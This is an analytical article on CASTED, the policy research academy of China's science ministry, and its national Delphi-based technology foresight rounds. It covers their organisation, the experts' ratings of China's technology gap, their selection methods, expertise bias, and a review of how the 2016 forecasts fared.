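# CASTED and China's National Technology Foresight

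## How a ministry research centre came to run the national forecasts

The Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development (中国科学技术发展战略研究院), or CASTED, is a research body of China's Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST). It studies science and innovation policy, advises the ministry on it, and runs the National Technology Foresight, a series of large expert surveys that inform the country's science plans. According to an undated World Economic Forum profile, *Chinese Academy of Science and Technology for Development (CASTED)*, the academy began in 1982 as the National Research Centre for Science and Technology for Development and became CASTED in 2007.

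CASTED's *Mission and Vision* (2021) lists foresight as one part of a wider programme that also covers innovation theory, the national innovation system, institutional reform and the links between technology and the economy. The programme's general aim is to serve national decision-makers.

### Foresight, Delphi surveys and five-year plans

Technology foresight is the organised study of which technologies will matter, when they may arrive and which to support. The Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao (2016) described its purpose as choosing the technologies and research areas likely to bring the greatest economic, environmental and social benefit. Chinese writers use two terms, 技术预测 (technology forecasting) and 技术预见 (technology foresight), and some insist on the difference. *Technology Foresight surveys in China* (Tsujino and Yokoo, 2006) summarises a Chinese Academy of Sciences report that treats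 foresight as a later development of forecasting, in which the organisers identify future needs and then prepare the capabilities to meet them. The ministry's series still uses 技术预测 in its Chinese name, but its purpose is foresight, since each round ends with a list of technologies for the state to back.

The main instrument is the Delphi survey, a questionnaire that many experts answer more than once. The organisers divide a field into sub-fields, and those into topics, which are technologies narrow enough for a specialist to judge. Every expert answers the same questions about when each technology will arrive, how important it is and how far behind China is. The organisers then send the questionnaire out again with the group's results, so that each expert can keep or revise the first judgement. The organisers treat the second set of answers as the consensus. Japan has run such surveys about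 every five years since 1971, and Tsujino and Yokoo, writing for Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, found that the Chinese questionnaires closely followed the Japanese model.

A Delphi survey produces the opinion its respondents settle on, and specialists have a stake in how their own field is regarded. Chinese organisers know this. Tsujino (2015), in *中国の技術予測活動の動向* (a Japanese article on trends in Chinese technology forecasting), describes a 2013 handbook from the Shanghai Institute for Science of Science, the city's foresight body. The handbook's editors advise organisers to consider each candidate's research area and the rivalries between candidates before finalising the panel.

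The forecasts are made for the five-year plan, the Chinese state's basic plan for the economy and society. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's economic planning agency, leads the drafting, and the national legislature approves the result. A separate plan for science and technology accompanies it. A foresight round is useful to the drafters only if its results are ready before they finish. CRDS's *研究開発の俯瞰報告書 主要国・地域の科学技術・イノベーション政策動向* (2025), a survey of national science policies from a Japanese government agency, covers the general plan for 2016 to 2020 and the science and innovation plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, issued for the same years in July 2016. There are also longer plans, such as the one for 2006 to 2020, which included targets for research spending (at least 2.5 percent of GDP) and dependence on foreign technology (30 percent or less).

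### The rounds before 2013

Chinese scientists were setting national priorities well before the practice was called foresight. *Foresight for Policymaking* (Mu, 2017), a presentation by a research director at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, goes back to the twelve-year science plan of 1956, for which more than a thousand scientists chose technologies and ranked priorities by a method similar to a Delphi survey. CASTED's own account, *History of S&T Foresight in China* (Yuan, 2022), starts later, in the reform years, when the government gave up what the slides call "blind and arrogant planning" and took an interest in management science. Enthusiasts founded the Chinese Society for Futures Studies in 1979 and translated foreign books on forecasting. In the 1980s the State Science and Technology Commission, MOST's predecessor, made forecasting one of its tasks. It brought experts together to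 look at priority areas, and one project set out to describe the state of Chinese science and technology in the year 2000 and the needs it would have to meet.

It is harder to establish which office inside the commission did the work. Yuan lists only a "Foresight Agency" for the first round. This presumably means a forecasting bureau of the commission in the early 1980s, but Yuan adds nothing about its staff, its methods or what became of it. The research centre that later became CASTED dates from the same years, but neither Yuan nor Mu says that it took part. For the 1990s, Yuan names the commission as organiser and Mu names MOST, and neither mentions the predecessor centre. CASTED inherited the series, but there is no good reason to credit it with the first three rounds.

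The figures below are Yuan's.

| Round | Dates | Fields | Technologies | Plan served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1980s | not given | not given | Seventh five-year science plan |
| Second | 1992–1995 | 4 | 61 | Ninth five-year science plan |
| Third | 1997–1999 | 10 | 220 | Tenth five-year science plan |
| Fourth | 2003–2005 | 9 | 794 | Eleventh five-year science plan; medium- and long-term plan for 2006–2020 |

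The technologies column is not a reliable measure of growth. Each round has a long list of candidates and a short list of selected technologies, and Yuan does not specify which list the 61 and the 220 come from. The 794 must be candidates, because Wenhui Bao reported that the next round's 2,087 candidates were 2.6 times as many as in the fourth, which puts the fourth at about 800.

Yuan's list has no round for the eighth plan (1991 to 1995) or the twelfth (2011 to 2015), so the ministry ran no national foresight between the mid-2000s and 2013. CASTED took its present name in that period.

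### The 2003–2005 round and the predecessor centre

The fourth round is the first in which the centre's involvement is documented. Tsujino and Yokoo write that MOST had been carrying out the survey since 2002 and that the National Research Center for Science and Technology for Development conducted the research. Their bibliography supports this with a summary report that the centre issued in September 2005. Another link is Ge Wang, who wrote a 2004 paper on the survey with three others and is very probably the "WANG Ge of CASTED" to whom Mu credits material in slides on the following round. Mu names only the ministry as organiser of the fourth round, which is consistent with Tsujino and Yokoo's account if the ministry owned the exercise and its research centre carried it out.

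Sources date the survey differently. Yuan gives 2003 to 2005, Mu gives 2002 to 2003, and a later paper on the results gives 2003 to 2006. This is probably because the fields were surveyed in batches. Information and communications, biotechnology and life science, and new materials came first, between 2002 and 2004. Energy, resources and environment, and advanced manufacturing followed in 2004 and 2005. The survey of agriculture, public safety, and population and health began in the autumn of 2005.

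Tsujino and Yokoo describe three stages. The researchers first analysed what the economy and society would need, from ten angles including urbanisation, energy structure, trade pressure and national security, and designed the questionnaire accordingly. They then ran the Delphi survey. In the last stage they selected the nationally important technologies and wrote the reports. The first six fields contained 42 sub-fields and 483 topics. Each topic had 17 questions, including ones on its importance, its likely date, China's technical level and the government policy it needed. The forecasts covered ten years for the first three fields and fifteen for the next three.

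The number of experts who took part depends on what is counted. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2004), in *Technology foresight and critical technology selection in China*, report more than 1,300 invitations for the first three fields and a 46.8 percent response rate in the second round. For six fields, Tsujino and Yokoo count 929 people who answered the second questionnaire, between 130 and 180 in each field, while Gong and Cheng (2010), in *China's technology foresight*, give about 1,000. Li and Chen (2010), in *National technology roadmapping of China*, give a total of 1,400 for all nine fields. Wenhui Bao called the next foresight round ten times larger, which would imply some 3,000 experts in this one. The figure of 929 is the most useful because it comes with a definition.

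The respondents placed China about five years behind the leading nations on roughly 90 percent of the topics. In information technology and in biotechnology, they judged China level with the leaders on about one topic in ten, including Chinese-language information processing, China's own third-generation mobile standard, genome sequencing and the cloning of animals from body cells. They rated advanced manufacturing worst, with no topics level with the leaders and 30 percent lagging by six to ten years. They put computers and software five years behind, and integrated circuits further behind than that.

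The researchers built an index of economic effect from three questions, on the prospects for industrial use, its cost and international competitiveness, and compared it with the answers on which industries each technology would help. Topics that would improve existing industries scored high, while the scores of those that would promote high-tech industry showed no clear pattern, a result that went against the fashion for high technology. Yang and colleagues report the same contrast for the first three fields, with a significant correlation for traditional industry and no visible pattern for high technology. The researchers concluded that China would depend on its existing industries for another five to ten years and had to speed up innovation in them.

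Yang and colleagues selected 21 critical technologies from the first three fields. Each technology grouped several survey topics. The ministry ended up with 90 key technologies, and in 2007 it arranged them into a national roadmap under five national needs and 30 strategic tasks. Li and Chen write that the eleventh science plan "partly adopted" the results, but they don't say which parts.

Timing may be one reason for the modest claim. The government announced its guidelines for 2006 to 2020 in February 2006, only a few months after the survey of the last three fields (agriculture, public safety and health) had started. Those three could hardly have informed the guidelines, though the other six could have. Mu goes further, arguing that before 2012 foresight had no systematic and direct arrangement for supporting policy. Mu works for a rival institution, but the judgement is easier to believe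 because it also covers that institution's own surveys. Tsujino and Yokoo, on the other hand, considered this round the first national survey made in connection with science planning, which is hard to reconcile with Yuan's account of three earlier rounds. It seems safe to say that the ministry meant the survey to serve the plans, and that the survey influenced them more through people and drafts than through any fixed procedure.

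### The renaming, and a minister as president

On 28 December 2007 MOST held a ceremony to open the centre under its new name. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *China Institute of Scientific and Technological Development Strategy Celebrates Its Establishment* (2008) uses an early English translation of that name, which the academy has since dropped. State Councilor Chen Zhili unveiled the name plate before more than 200 guests, and the science minister, Wan Gang, and his predecessor, Xu Guanhua, gave speeches. Wan became the academy's president while remaining minister.

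The ministry set the academy four goals: to take part in the "top-level design" of national science strategy, to organise research on key strategic questions, to train specialists, and to provide a platform for cooperation. Foresight does not appear by name among them. The notice also describes a "large network centered around a small nucleus", which suggests a modest permanent staff that draws on outside experts. A Delphi survey suits that arrangement because a small team can write the questions and analyse the replies, while experts in laboratories and companies supply the knowledge.

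Wan's double role continued after the opening, and Tsujino still lists the minister as president in early 2015. Wan later led the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's top scientific organisation, for a decade until a successor took over in July 2026, according to Caixin's *Hydraulics Scientist Tapped to Lead China’s Top Science Association* (2026).

A later president, Hu Zhijian, rose through the ministry's ranks. According to *Hu Zhijian*, an undated World Economic Forum profile, Hu worked at the State Science and Technology Commission, spent seven years as deputy head of the ministry's policy department, and took a senior Communist Party post at CASTED in 2009. From 2010 Hu was also deputy director of the group that researched and drafted the twelfth five-year science plan.

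### An adviser inside the ministry

CASTED is an in-house think tank, so its parent ministry is also its chief client. The ministry commissions the national foresight, as Wenhui Bao reported of the round that began in 2013, then receives the results and passes them into the planning process. The formal procedure for choosing the academy's leaders is not public, but the ministry almost certainly chooses them, judging by the two presidents above, one a serving minister and the other a career ministry official.

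The advantage is access, since Hu held leading posts among both the forecasters and the people writing the plan at the same time. Few outside institutes could hope for that. According to a 2015 opinion article in China Daily, independent Chinese think tanks have fewer channels to senior decision-makers than those with a government background, but the government-sponsored ones face considerable restrictions on how they use their money and spend most of it on building platforms. The article is about institutes of international strategy, so it applies to CASTED only by analogy.

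This arrangement reduces CASTED's independence, though by how much is difficult to measure. A CASTED researcher who thought the ministry was backing the wrong technology would have had to tell the minister, who for years also headed the academy. The ministry also controls publication. In the 2003–2005 round, the questionnaire included questions about national security, but the published reports omitted the answers, and the nationally important technologies went into separate internal documents. No public evidence shows that the ministry changed a result, but an outsider who cannot compare the survey answers with the final selection could not tell if it had.

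The low marks that respondents gave China in that round count against the idea that the survey existed to flatter the government, but they are weaker evidence of independence than they seem, because a ministry that wants a larger research budget can use a gap with the leading countries to argue for one. A survey that the ministry did not run is a better check. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the country's largest research organisation, questioned experts on 409 topics in four fields between 2003 and 2005, and China's best score in any field was no higher than 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 means close to world level and 1 means leading the world. The Chinese Academy of Engineering also runs its own exercises, with the National Natural Science Foundation. *中国工程科技2040技术预见方法体系及其应用* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the most recent, a study to 2040 whose two Delphi rounds covered more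 than 900 technologies in 11 fields.

### The Party commission above the ministry

In March 2023 the national legislature approved a reorganisation that put a Communist Party body, the Central Science and Technology Commission, above MOST. According to CRDS, the commission draws up science policy and the ministry carries it out. The commission also decides on major projects and sets the direction of research. It has no website and releases no information of its own. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang became publicly identifiable as its director through a speech at a national science conference in June 2024.

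Analysts differ on how this affected the ministry. In *The Technocracy*, an analysis from the now closed American research group MacroPolo, Jackson Martin argues that MOST gained authority. It gave up managing research projects, but the whole ministry became the commission's executive office, so other agencies will read its documents as the will of the top leadership. Naughton, Cheung and colleagues (2023) are less positive in *Reorganization of China's Science and Technology System*. They consider most of the measures reasonable if one accepts that research should serve immediate policy goals. But they expect the bureaucratic conflicts to move elsewhere, and they expect that subordinating research to security will greatly harm Chinese science.

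The change gives CASTED's forecasts a shorter route to decision-makers, because its parent ministry now works directly for the Party's leadership. But the ministry no longer sets the priorities itself, and the commission has its own advisory committee for major decisions. Other advisers are also well placed to influence those decisions. The Chinese Academy of Sciences received the official title of "National S&T Think Tank" in 2025, according to the academy's *CAS Releases Think Tank Outputs in Beijing* (2026).

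The academy stayed in the ministry, although the centre that runs China's high-tech industrial zones moved to the industry ministry in 2023. CRDS still listed CASTED among MOST's affiliated institutions in 2025. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *Affiliated Agencies* also lists it. That web page is undated but must be later than the reform, because it includes centres founded in 2024. Neither list gives a president, staff number or budget for the academy, and as of late 2026 public sources do not establish who leads it.

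## The fifth national foresight, 2013 to 2015

In 2013 MOST commissioned CASTED to run a new round of foresight for the 2016 to 2020 science plan. Most of what is public about it comes from two newspaper reports. In May 2016 Wenhui Bao covered a talk in Shanghai by Wang Hongguang, a researcher at CASTED. Chen (2016) gave a fuller account that August in *10年后，科技与你这样相遇*, published in Science and Technology Daily, the ministry's newspaper. Both reporters relied on people who worked on the project and quoted no one else.

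### How the round worked

According to Tsujino, CASTED began with an assessment of China's technology in 2013 and was running the Delphi survey in 2014. It planned to select the key technologies and design roadmaps for them by 2015. Tsujino says the forecasts looked five to ten years ahead, while Mu says ten.

CASTED arranged the material in the usual three levels, which it called field, sub-field and key technology (for example, storing hydrogen in solid materials). Yuan (2025) explains in *Navigating Expert-AI Synergy in Technology Foresight* that CASTED usually organises its experts in the same way. Each field has a group leader and each sub-field a team leader. Below them are a core group of experts and then a much larger number who only answer the questionnaire.

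In early 2014 the foresight covered 12 fields. Nine came from the previous round, and CASTED had added oceans, transport, and earth observation and navigation, three fields that Tsujino considered closer to practical use than the rest. The final list had 14 fields, apparently because CASTED added urban development and split "resources and environment" in two. Chen discusses resources and environment separately, and Wenhui Bao counted both resources and urbanisation among the new fields.

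The comparison of Chinese and foreign technology came first, and experts from the 12 fields presented their findings at a meeting in Beijing in February 2014. Cao Jianlin, a vice-minister, told them to work from a national standpoint and to keep the forecasts close to economic and social needs. Cao also wanted them to learn from foreign experience and to coordinate research across fields, including research on ideas that most experts did not accept.

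Experts rated 1,426 technologies against foreign levels. The project leader told Chen that nobody in China had measured the gap quantitatively before. This claim is hard to accept as stated, because the 2003–2005 questionnaire had already covered China's technical level and produced estimates in years. The scoring method and the number of technologies were probably new.

For the Delphi survey, CASTED cut an initial pool of about 10,000 technologies to some 2,000 candidates and put the questionnaire online for the first time. Neither newspaper printed the questions, but Yuan's 2025 slides show the standard form. It has the usual questions on importance, timing and the gap with leading countries, as well as questions on China's research capability and the effects on industry, the environment and quality of life. The 2003–2005 questionnaire covered many of the same topics, so the one for the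 fifth foresight very likely did too. After the second round of answers, the organisers test whether the experts have reached a consensus.

The survey collected 116,000 forms from a reported total of more than 30,000 experts, and the project leader called it the largest foresight survey ever held anywhere. Wenhui Bao wrote of 31,000 experts, but Chen used 人次, a Chinese unit that counts a person again each time he or she takes part. If the total includes both rounds, the number of individuals could be much lower. There were slightly under four forms per participation, so each form probably covered one technology. On that assumption, each candidate technology received about 56 forms, or 28 per round, which is a respectable panel but much smaller than the total suggests.

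The sources also differ on how many technologies there were.

| Stage | Technologies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Initial pool | about 10,000 | Wenhui Bao |
| Comparison with foreign levels | 1,426 | Chen |
| Candidates for selection | 2,087 | Wenhui Bao |
| Total for the round, stage not given | 2,035 | Yuan |
| Key technologies of the 14 fields | 280 | Wenhui Bao, Chen |
| National key technologies | 100 | Chen |

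No source explains why 2,087 and 2,035 differ. They may be counts of the same list before and after late editing. The 1,426 probably belong to the earlier comparison, which CASTED began before the list of candidates was complete.

### What CASTED selected

CASTED combined the survey with other methods, 16 in total by Wang's count. They included patent analysis, counts of scientific papers, site visits, scenarios, and the analytic hierarchy process, in which judges compare criteria in pairs to decide how much weight each gets. Chen gives four criteria for the final choice: scientific soundness, how advanced the technology is, importance and feasibility. The weights are not public, so outsiders cannot tell why one technology made the list and another did not.

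Of the 100 national key technologies, 40 are expected to bring a major breakthrough and 60 to bring major benefits. The second group includes industrial robots and mobile internet built on 5G and new forms of Wi-Fi. For the first time, the forecasters also estimated economic, ecological and social returns. They identified 30 technologies worth 100 billion yuan and another 53 worth 50 billion. Some of the estimates depend heavily on indirect effects. For example, the forecasters estimated that rare-earth materials would generate 30 billion yuan a year in new output, but also credited them with 500 billion yuan of added value in related industries.

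Two further lists, one of disruptive technologies and one of non-consensus technologies, were new to Chinese foresight. CASTED defined a disruptive technology as one that could at least partly change the pattern of science, the economy or the environment, and greatly affect people's lives. Its examples were cancer vaccines, "super batteries" and organs grown from stem cells. A non-consensus technology is one that only a few countries or scientists pursue and most experts do not yet accept, but that could have equally large effects. The examples were the control of cell ageing, the everyday use of hydrogen energy, and synthetic life.

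The non-consensus list addresses a weakness of the Delphi method, which favors agreement and so tends to discard ideas that only a few specialists believe in. CASTED must have found these technologies another way. Chen says the researchers proposed a method for this, but the article does not describe it.

### Delivery to the thirteenth plan

Yuan has the round ending in 2015, but in mid-May 2016 Wang still described choosing the 100 national technologies as future work. The government completed the science plan in July 2016, so the drafters could have had the final 100 for little more than ten weeks at most. They could instead have used the 280 field technologies, or whatever CASTED passed to the ministry along the way. Neither newspaper mentioned the roadmaps that Tsujino had expected.

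Yuan claims only that the round provided "reference" for the plan, which is probably about right. The two most clearly resemble each other in how they describe where China stood. The first chapter of the State Council's *National 13th Five-Year Plan for S&T Innovation* (2016) describes China as catching up in some areas and keeping pace or leading in others. This was also the survey's main finding, though the chapter does not credit the survey. Wan Gang, the science minister, had used CASTED's phrase for it at a press conference in February 2016, China News Service reported.

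### Behind, level or ahead

The phrase is 三跑并存, roughly "three kinds of running at once". It means that China runs behind the leaders in some technologies, beside them in others, and ahead in the rest. Speaking in Shanghai, Wang gave the shares as 54 percent behind and 30 percent level. Wenhui Bao did not print a figure for the lead, but subtraction leaves 16 percent. The newspaper also applied the percentages to China's "research teams", although the survey had rated technologies. This may be loose wording, but it makes the shares less certain.

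Wang also put China's overall level at about 68, with the United States at 100. It is unknown how CASTED calculated this score. The score cannot be converted into years, so it cannot be compared with the five-year lag that Tsujino and Yokoo reported for most topics in the previous round. The experts now judged China level or ahead on almost half of the technologies, which suggests rapid progress, but part of the change may come from differences in the list of technologies and the form of the question.

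In February 2018 Wan said that China led or kept pace in a growing number of areas, according to a report carried by CATAS, China's tropical agriculture academy. Pan and Liu (2026), in *世界科技发展中的中国*, write that the country is gradually moving away from imitation.

Foreign analysts partly agree. *How China Is Outperforming the United States in Critical Technologies* (2025), by the American think tank ITIF, puts China ahead in the vast majority of critical fields, with scientific publications as a key indicator. That is a much higher assessment than the survey's 68 out of 100. Nine years of growth explain part of the difference. The choice of measure explains another part, since a country can publish the most papers on a technology and still import the machines that make it. Kennedy's *China's High-Tech Drive in 10 Charts* calls China's progress "enormous yet uneven", which is closer to what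 the survey found.

### Experts as judges of their own fields

Most of the people who rated a technology presumably worked in or near its field, and so had a stake in the result. Liu, Zhou and Liao (2016), in *Application of Big Data Analysis Methods for Technology Foresight*, object that such foresight relies on experts' experience, tends to be subjective, and lacks reliability and validity. CASTED accepts part of the criticism. Yuan lists personal bias among the weaknesses of traditional foresight, but maintains that judging new technologies by quantitative methods alone is "almost unimaginable".

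The bias affects some results more than others. Every specialist has a reason to give high scores for importance. This matters little within a field, where the scores all rise together, but it can distort the choice between fields. Specialists have conflicting incentives when they assess the gap with foreign countries, because a lag helps to justify a larger budget but they also want recognition for having caught up.

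CASTED had several safeguards. The second round of questions lets experts correct a careless or extreme answer, but it does nothing about a bias that the whole panel shares, because answers with that bias would still pass the consensus test. The mix of respondents is more useful because it included people from companies as well as universities and institutes. A manager who has to buy a technology has less reason to overrate it than the scientist who develops it. Patent and publication data are better still because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the field. But neither newspaper reported how those data compared with the ratings, or whether CASTED changed any ratings because of them.

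Cutting the list from 280 technologies to 100 should also have helped, because it forced the fields to compete. How much it helped depends on who chose the 100, and their names are not public. Cao's instruction to take a national standpoint shows that the ministry knew about the problem, but appealing to duty does little to prevent it.

*The 8th Science and Technology Foresight Survey* (2005), from Japan's foresight institute NISTEP, went further and included an appendix on expertise bias. If CASTED published specialists' answers separately from those of people in neighbouring areas, readers could see how large the effect was. Without that breakdown, the ranking across fields is the least reliable part of the round. The broad finding that China still trailed in about half of the technologies is more credible. The State Council conceded in the same year that foreigners still controlled key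 technologies in key areas.

### The ten-year forecasts in 2026

Japan also checks whether its forecasts come true. Wang Yiming (2014), in *技术预见及其国际比较*, cites a 1994 Japanese review that found 64 percent of earlier topics had come about fully or in part. According to Zhou and colleagues, the Chinese Academy of Engineering evaluated its methods and the influence of its results as part of its study to 2040. CASTED does not appear to have published a check of the fifth round, whose ten-year forecast period ended in 2026. The few forecasts specific enough to test were fairly accurate.

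The forecasters expected Chinese supercomputers to become ten times faster than Sunway TaihuLight, which had just become the fastest in the world. Chen's article gives the target as 10^14 operations a second. This is a misprint, because that speed would be a thousand times slower than TaihuLight, and the article also calls the target exascale, which means 10^18. In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for a simulation that ran at 1.2 × 10^18 operations a second on a newer Sunway machine. The team used single-precision arithmetic, which is less demanding than the double precision used for the Top500 ranking, and China did not enter the machine in that ranking. If single-precision results count, the forecast came true five years early.

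CASTED forecast that BeiDou, China's satellite navigation system, would provide worldwide service by 2020, and that annual output from satellite navigation and location services would exceed 400 billion yuan. China launched the last satellite in June 2020 and opened the global service in July. The industry's association estimated that year's output at about 403 billion yuan. CASTED also selected a submersible that could take three people to 11,000 metres. In November 2020, the Fendouzhe carried three people to 10,909 metres in the Mariana Trench.

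These successes are weaker evidence of good foresight than they might seem, because CASTED was partly predicting what its own government had decided to build. All three were state projects, and the government had already set 2020 as the date for BeiDou.

Robots depended more on the market, and the results were mixed. The forecasters expected Chinese industrial robots to reach an advanced international level within five years and to spread through industries such as aviation, shipbuilding and car-making. Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to the International Federation of Robotics. But 2024 was also the first year in which Chinese manufacturers outsold foreign ones in China, which suggests that the quality of Chinese robots took longer than five years to catch up.

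The forecasters also wrote that within ten years robots would be as common as the internet was in 2016. About half of China's population was online then, and a far smaller share lives or works with a robot now. An undated article from Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, discusses what humanoid robots still need before industry can produce them on a large scale.

Other forecasts are too vague to score. One was that information would travel at close to the speed of light, which radio signals already do. Another was that people could "hopefully" go online through street lamps.

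Artificial intelligence is almost missing from the public account. Chen mentions smart cars, brain science and brain-computer interfaces but never uses the term, although Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol five months earlier. The State Council named artificial intelligence that summer among the fields advancing "by leaps and bounds". The experts may well have rated AI technologies under information without the result reaching the newspaper, since Chen names only some of the 100 selected technologies.

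## The sixth national foresight and the institute behind it

The sixth round supported the fourteenth five-year plan for science and technology (2021 to 2025) and a new medium- and long-term plan for 2021 to 2035. Yuan named both plans in a 2022 talk that is still the fullest public account of the round, although only a few of the slides cover it. The public record does not include the number of experts, the number of technologies or the results, but there is more information about how the ministry organised the work.

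### A round for two plans

Yuan dates the round "2018-2000". The "2000" is evidently a mistake for 2020, the last year before both plans began, but no other source confirms that date. The work may also have run late, as it did in the fifth round.

The start is better documented. Shi, Chu and Wang, who all worked at a MOST research centre, date it to 2019 in *Prediction and Enlightenment of Technology Trends in Major Developed Countries and Regions* (2023). They cite a notice of the launch meeting that the ministry posted in late February 2019. Li Meng, a vice-minister, chaired the meeting. Yuan's earlier date probably includes the preparations.

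In the month of the launch meeting, the Ministry of Science and Technology (2019) also asked the public for advice on the long-term plan. Vice-Premier Liu He, the head of a leading group on reform and innovation in technology, called for a comprehensive assessment of global technology trends, as Jun Mai reported in the South China Morning Post. Drafting had begun by the end of September, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *转发科技部《2021—2035年国家中长期科技发展规划面向社会征集研究单位开展重大问题研究公告》的通知* (2019), which invited universities, companies and even international organisations to study difficult questions for the drafters. The survey therefore overlapped with the drafting, and the drafters could ask for interim findings. That should have suited them better than the fifth round, whose final list came very late, though CASTED was only one of their many sources of advice.

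A leading group supervised the round. MOST headed it, presumably through its minister, and the vice-minister in charge of the work was deputy head. According to Yuan, the members were the top officials ("main responsible comrades", a standard phrase) of ten government departments and three scientific bodies. The departments were the National Development and Reform Commission, the health commission, and the ministries of education, industry, finance, natural resources, environment, transport, housing and agriculture. The scientific bodies were the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the China Association for Science and Technology.

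The fifth round also had a leading group, but Mu does not list its members, so it is uncertain how much of this was new. The membership makes sense because the planning commission drafts the general plan, the finance ministry controls the money, and most of the other departments regulate or buy the technologies in question. The three scientific bodies had all run their own foresight studies, and a seat on the group gave them less reason to dispute the outcome. The group could provide the systematic link to policy that Mu found missing before 2012. Ministries could also use it to bargain, since each has a sector to promote. No public source establishes how often the group met or whether it changed the list of technologies.

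Yuan counts "16+1" fields in the sixth round but doesn't name them. The notation probably comes from the fifth round, for which Mu counts "12+1" fields. Urbanisation is last in Mu's list, and CASTED had already settled on the other twelve in early 2014, so the "+1" seems to have meant a field added late. If CASTED used the notation the same way again, the sixth round had sixteen agreed fields and one late addition. The added field may have been artificial intelligence, or CASTED may have placed artificial intelligence under information technology.

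### No published results on AI

CASTED does not appear to have published the results of the sixth round. There is no public list of key technologies. For AI there are no expected dates and no estimate of China's gap with the leading countries.

Such estimates very probably exist inside the ministry. CASTED's standard questionnaire covers timing and the foreign gap for every technology, and a Chinese survey of 17 fields in 2019 is very unlikely to have left out AI. Newspapers reported the fifth round's results within months, so the silence this time may be deliberate. One possible reason is the trade war with the United States, because a list of technologies in which China lags could help a foreign government choose what to restrict. This is a guess, and no official has given a reason.

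Yuan's slides from November 2025 contain the closest thing to a CASTED figure on AI, in a chart of research topics that are attracting attention, apparently drawn from papers and patents. AI accounts for 22.8 percent of the topics, slightly less than biology and health at 24.0 percent. A second chart divides the AI topics into 11 groups. The percentages in the two charts are consistent with a total of 263 topics, 60 of them on AI, and the largest AI group seems to be smart healthcare, with nine. The charts measure attention, without dates or comparisons between countries, and nothing connects them with the sixth round.

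### The institute and its people

Yuan's affiliation is the only way to identify the unit behind the foresight. In April 2022 Yuan belonged to CASTED's Institute of S&T Foresight and Statistics, and in November 2025 to its Institute of S&T Planning and Foresight. These are most likely the same institute under a new name, since Yuan spoke on the same subject for both, but it may also have merged with another unit. CASTED has published no explanation in English. If the new name reflects the institute's duties, the forecasters now work alongside people who study or help draft the plans. But the name is weak evidence, because English names of Chinese institutes vary with the translator. No public source gives the institute's director or the size of its staff.

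Yuan Like explains the series abroad more often than anyone else, but no source credits Yuan with leading a round. Yuan gave the 2022 talk on its history and the 2025 talk on its methods, both at events connected with the Higher School of Economics in Moscow. The description of the leading group suggests that Yuan had inside knowledge of the sixth round, but no source documents Yuan's part in it.

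Wang Hongguang presented the results of the fifth round, and Ge Wang provided the material on its organisation and schedule that Mu reproduced. Ge Wang very probably wrote about the fourth round as well, and would then be the only researcher with a documented link to two rounds.

The record names only senior officials for the sixth round. Besides Li Meng, it names Hu Zhijian, CASTED's president during the round. According to Shine's *Planning for the technology of the future* (2019), Hu spoke that year at a Shanghai forum where about 200 experts discussed China's technology up to 2035. Hu would have been responsible for the academy's work on the survey, but what Hu did is not on record. The scientists who led the 17 fields are also unknown, and they matter more than the officials for judging the results.

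### From trend reports to a list of key technologies

In the 2025 talk Yuan divided a foresight exercise into four stages and suggested uses for AI in most of them.

| Stage | Main work | Suggested use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and trends | Study global trends and work out what the economy and society will need | Simulate future scenarios; predict demand from social media and user behaviour |
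| List and evaluation | Draw up the candidate technologies and have experts assess them | Search papers and patents for active topics and for technologies that are converging |
| Selection | Group the candidates and choose the key technologies | Compare the costs and returns of rival technical routes |
| Use of the results | Advise planners, publish reports and roadmaps, support other departments and local governments | None named |

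Yuan relies partly on foreign work for the trends. The slides list seven examples, including *Global Trends 2040* from the US National Intelligence Council and reports from the Japanese and South Korean foresight institutes. Shi and colleagues used the same approach when they summarised three Western reports for Chinese planners. This saves effort, but borrowed forecasts go out of date quickly. In 2023, Shi and colleagues passed on the judgement that artificial general intelligence would be hard to achieve within 20 years. It came from a NATO report of March 2020, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT.

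CASTED has also studied how other countries organise their surveys. Its paper *The Fifth National Technology Forecasting Practice Innovation in Korea* examines the forecast South Korea published in March 2017 and makes recommendations for China's own. It credits the Koreans with better organisation, new methods, a fuller questionnaire and more effort to make the results widely usable.

The experts assess the technologies in a Delphi survey. Yuan's questionnaire has 14 items for each technology. It covers the usual topics of importance, timing, the gap with other countries and likely effects. It also covers how the technology should be developed, whether China will hold its own intellectual property in it within five years, and what measures the government should take. The last item is an open comment. According to Mu, experts in the fifth round also had to estimate costs and name sources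 of research funding. Yuan's questionnaire includes neither question, although planners need to know what a technology costs before they can compare it with another.

Yuan's list also has no question about how well the respondent knows the technology. CASTED would need one to measure the bias of specialists, and the actual form may include it.

Yuan's heading for the selection stage is "Do Something but not Everything". A key technology should meet four criteria:

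- Importance: it is crucial for the economy and for national security.
- Universality: many industries can use it.
- Driving force: it helps other technologies to advance.
- Practicality: it can be applied within five to ten years, works with other technologies and leads to products that the market wants.

Yuan adds a fifth point, "dynamic updates", which is that the government should revise the whole list as national goals, foreign competition and China's abilities change.

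Universality and driving force overlap a good deal, and a general-purpose technology such as AI would do well on both. The practicality criterion causes more difficulty because its limit of five to ten years suits a five-year plan, but the sixth round also had to serve a fifteen-year plan. Applied strictly, the criterion would exclude technologies that won't be ready until the early 2030s or later, even though research on such technologies is what a long-term plan is best placed to support. Yuan does not discuss this conflict.

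Mu explains that in the fifth round, a national key technology had to be one in which China could take a leading role. Yuan's criteria for the sixth round have no such condition, so a technology in which China is far behind could still qualify if the economy or national security depended on it. This would fit a government worried about foreign supplies, although security was not a new concern, since Mu's definition of a key technology already mentioned national defence.

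It is hard to judge how much freedom the experts have at this stage. According to Mu, an expert panel made the national selection in the fifth round. But Yuan writes that foresight is meant to form priorities that "reflect the will of the state". Experts who take that seriously have to consider what the leadership wants as well as what the survey found, and a reader cannot tell from the final list how much each influenced the choices.

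The results then go to planners as a list of key technologies, with recommendations for major research projects. Yuan also expects the organisers to publish reports and industrial roadmaps, propose research that several departments can share, and give local governments a basis for their own foresight. No such report or roadmap for the sixth round seems to be publicly available.

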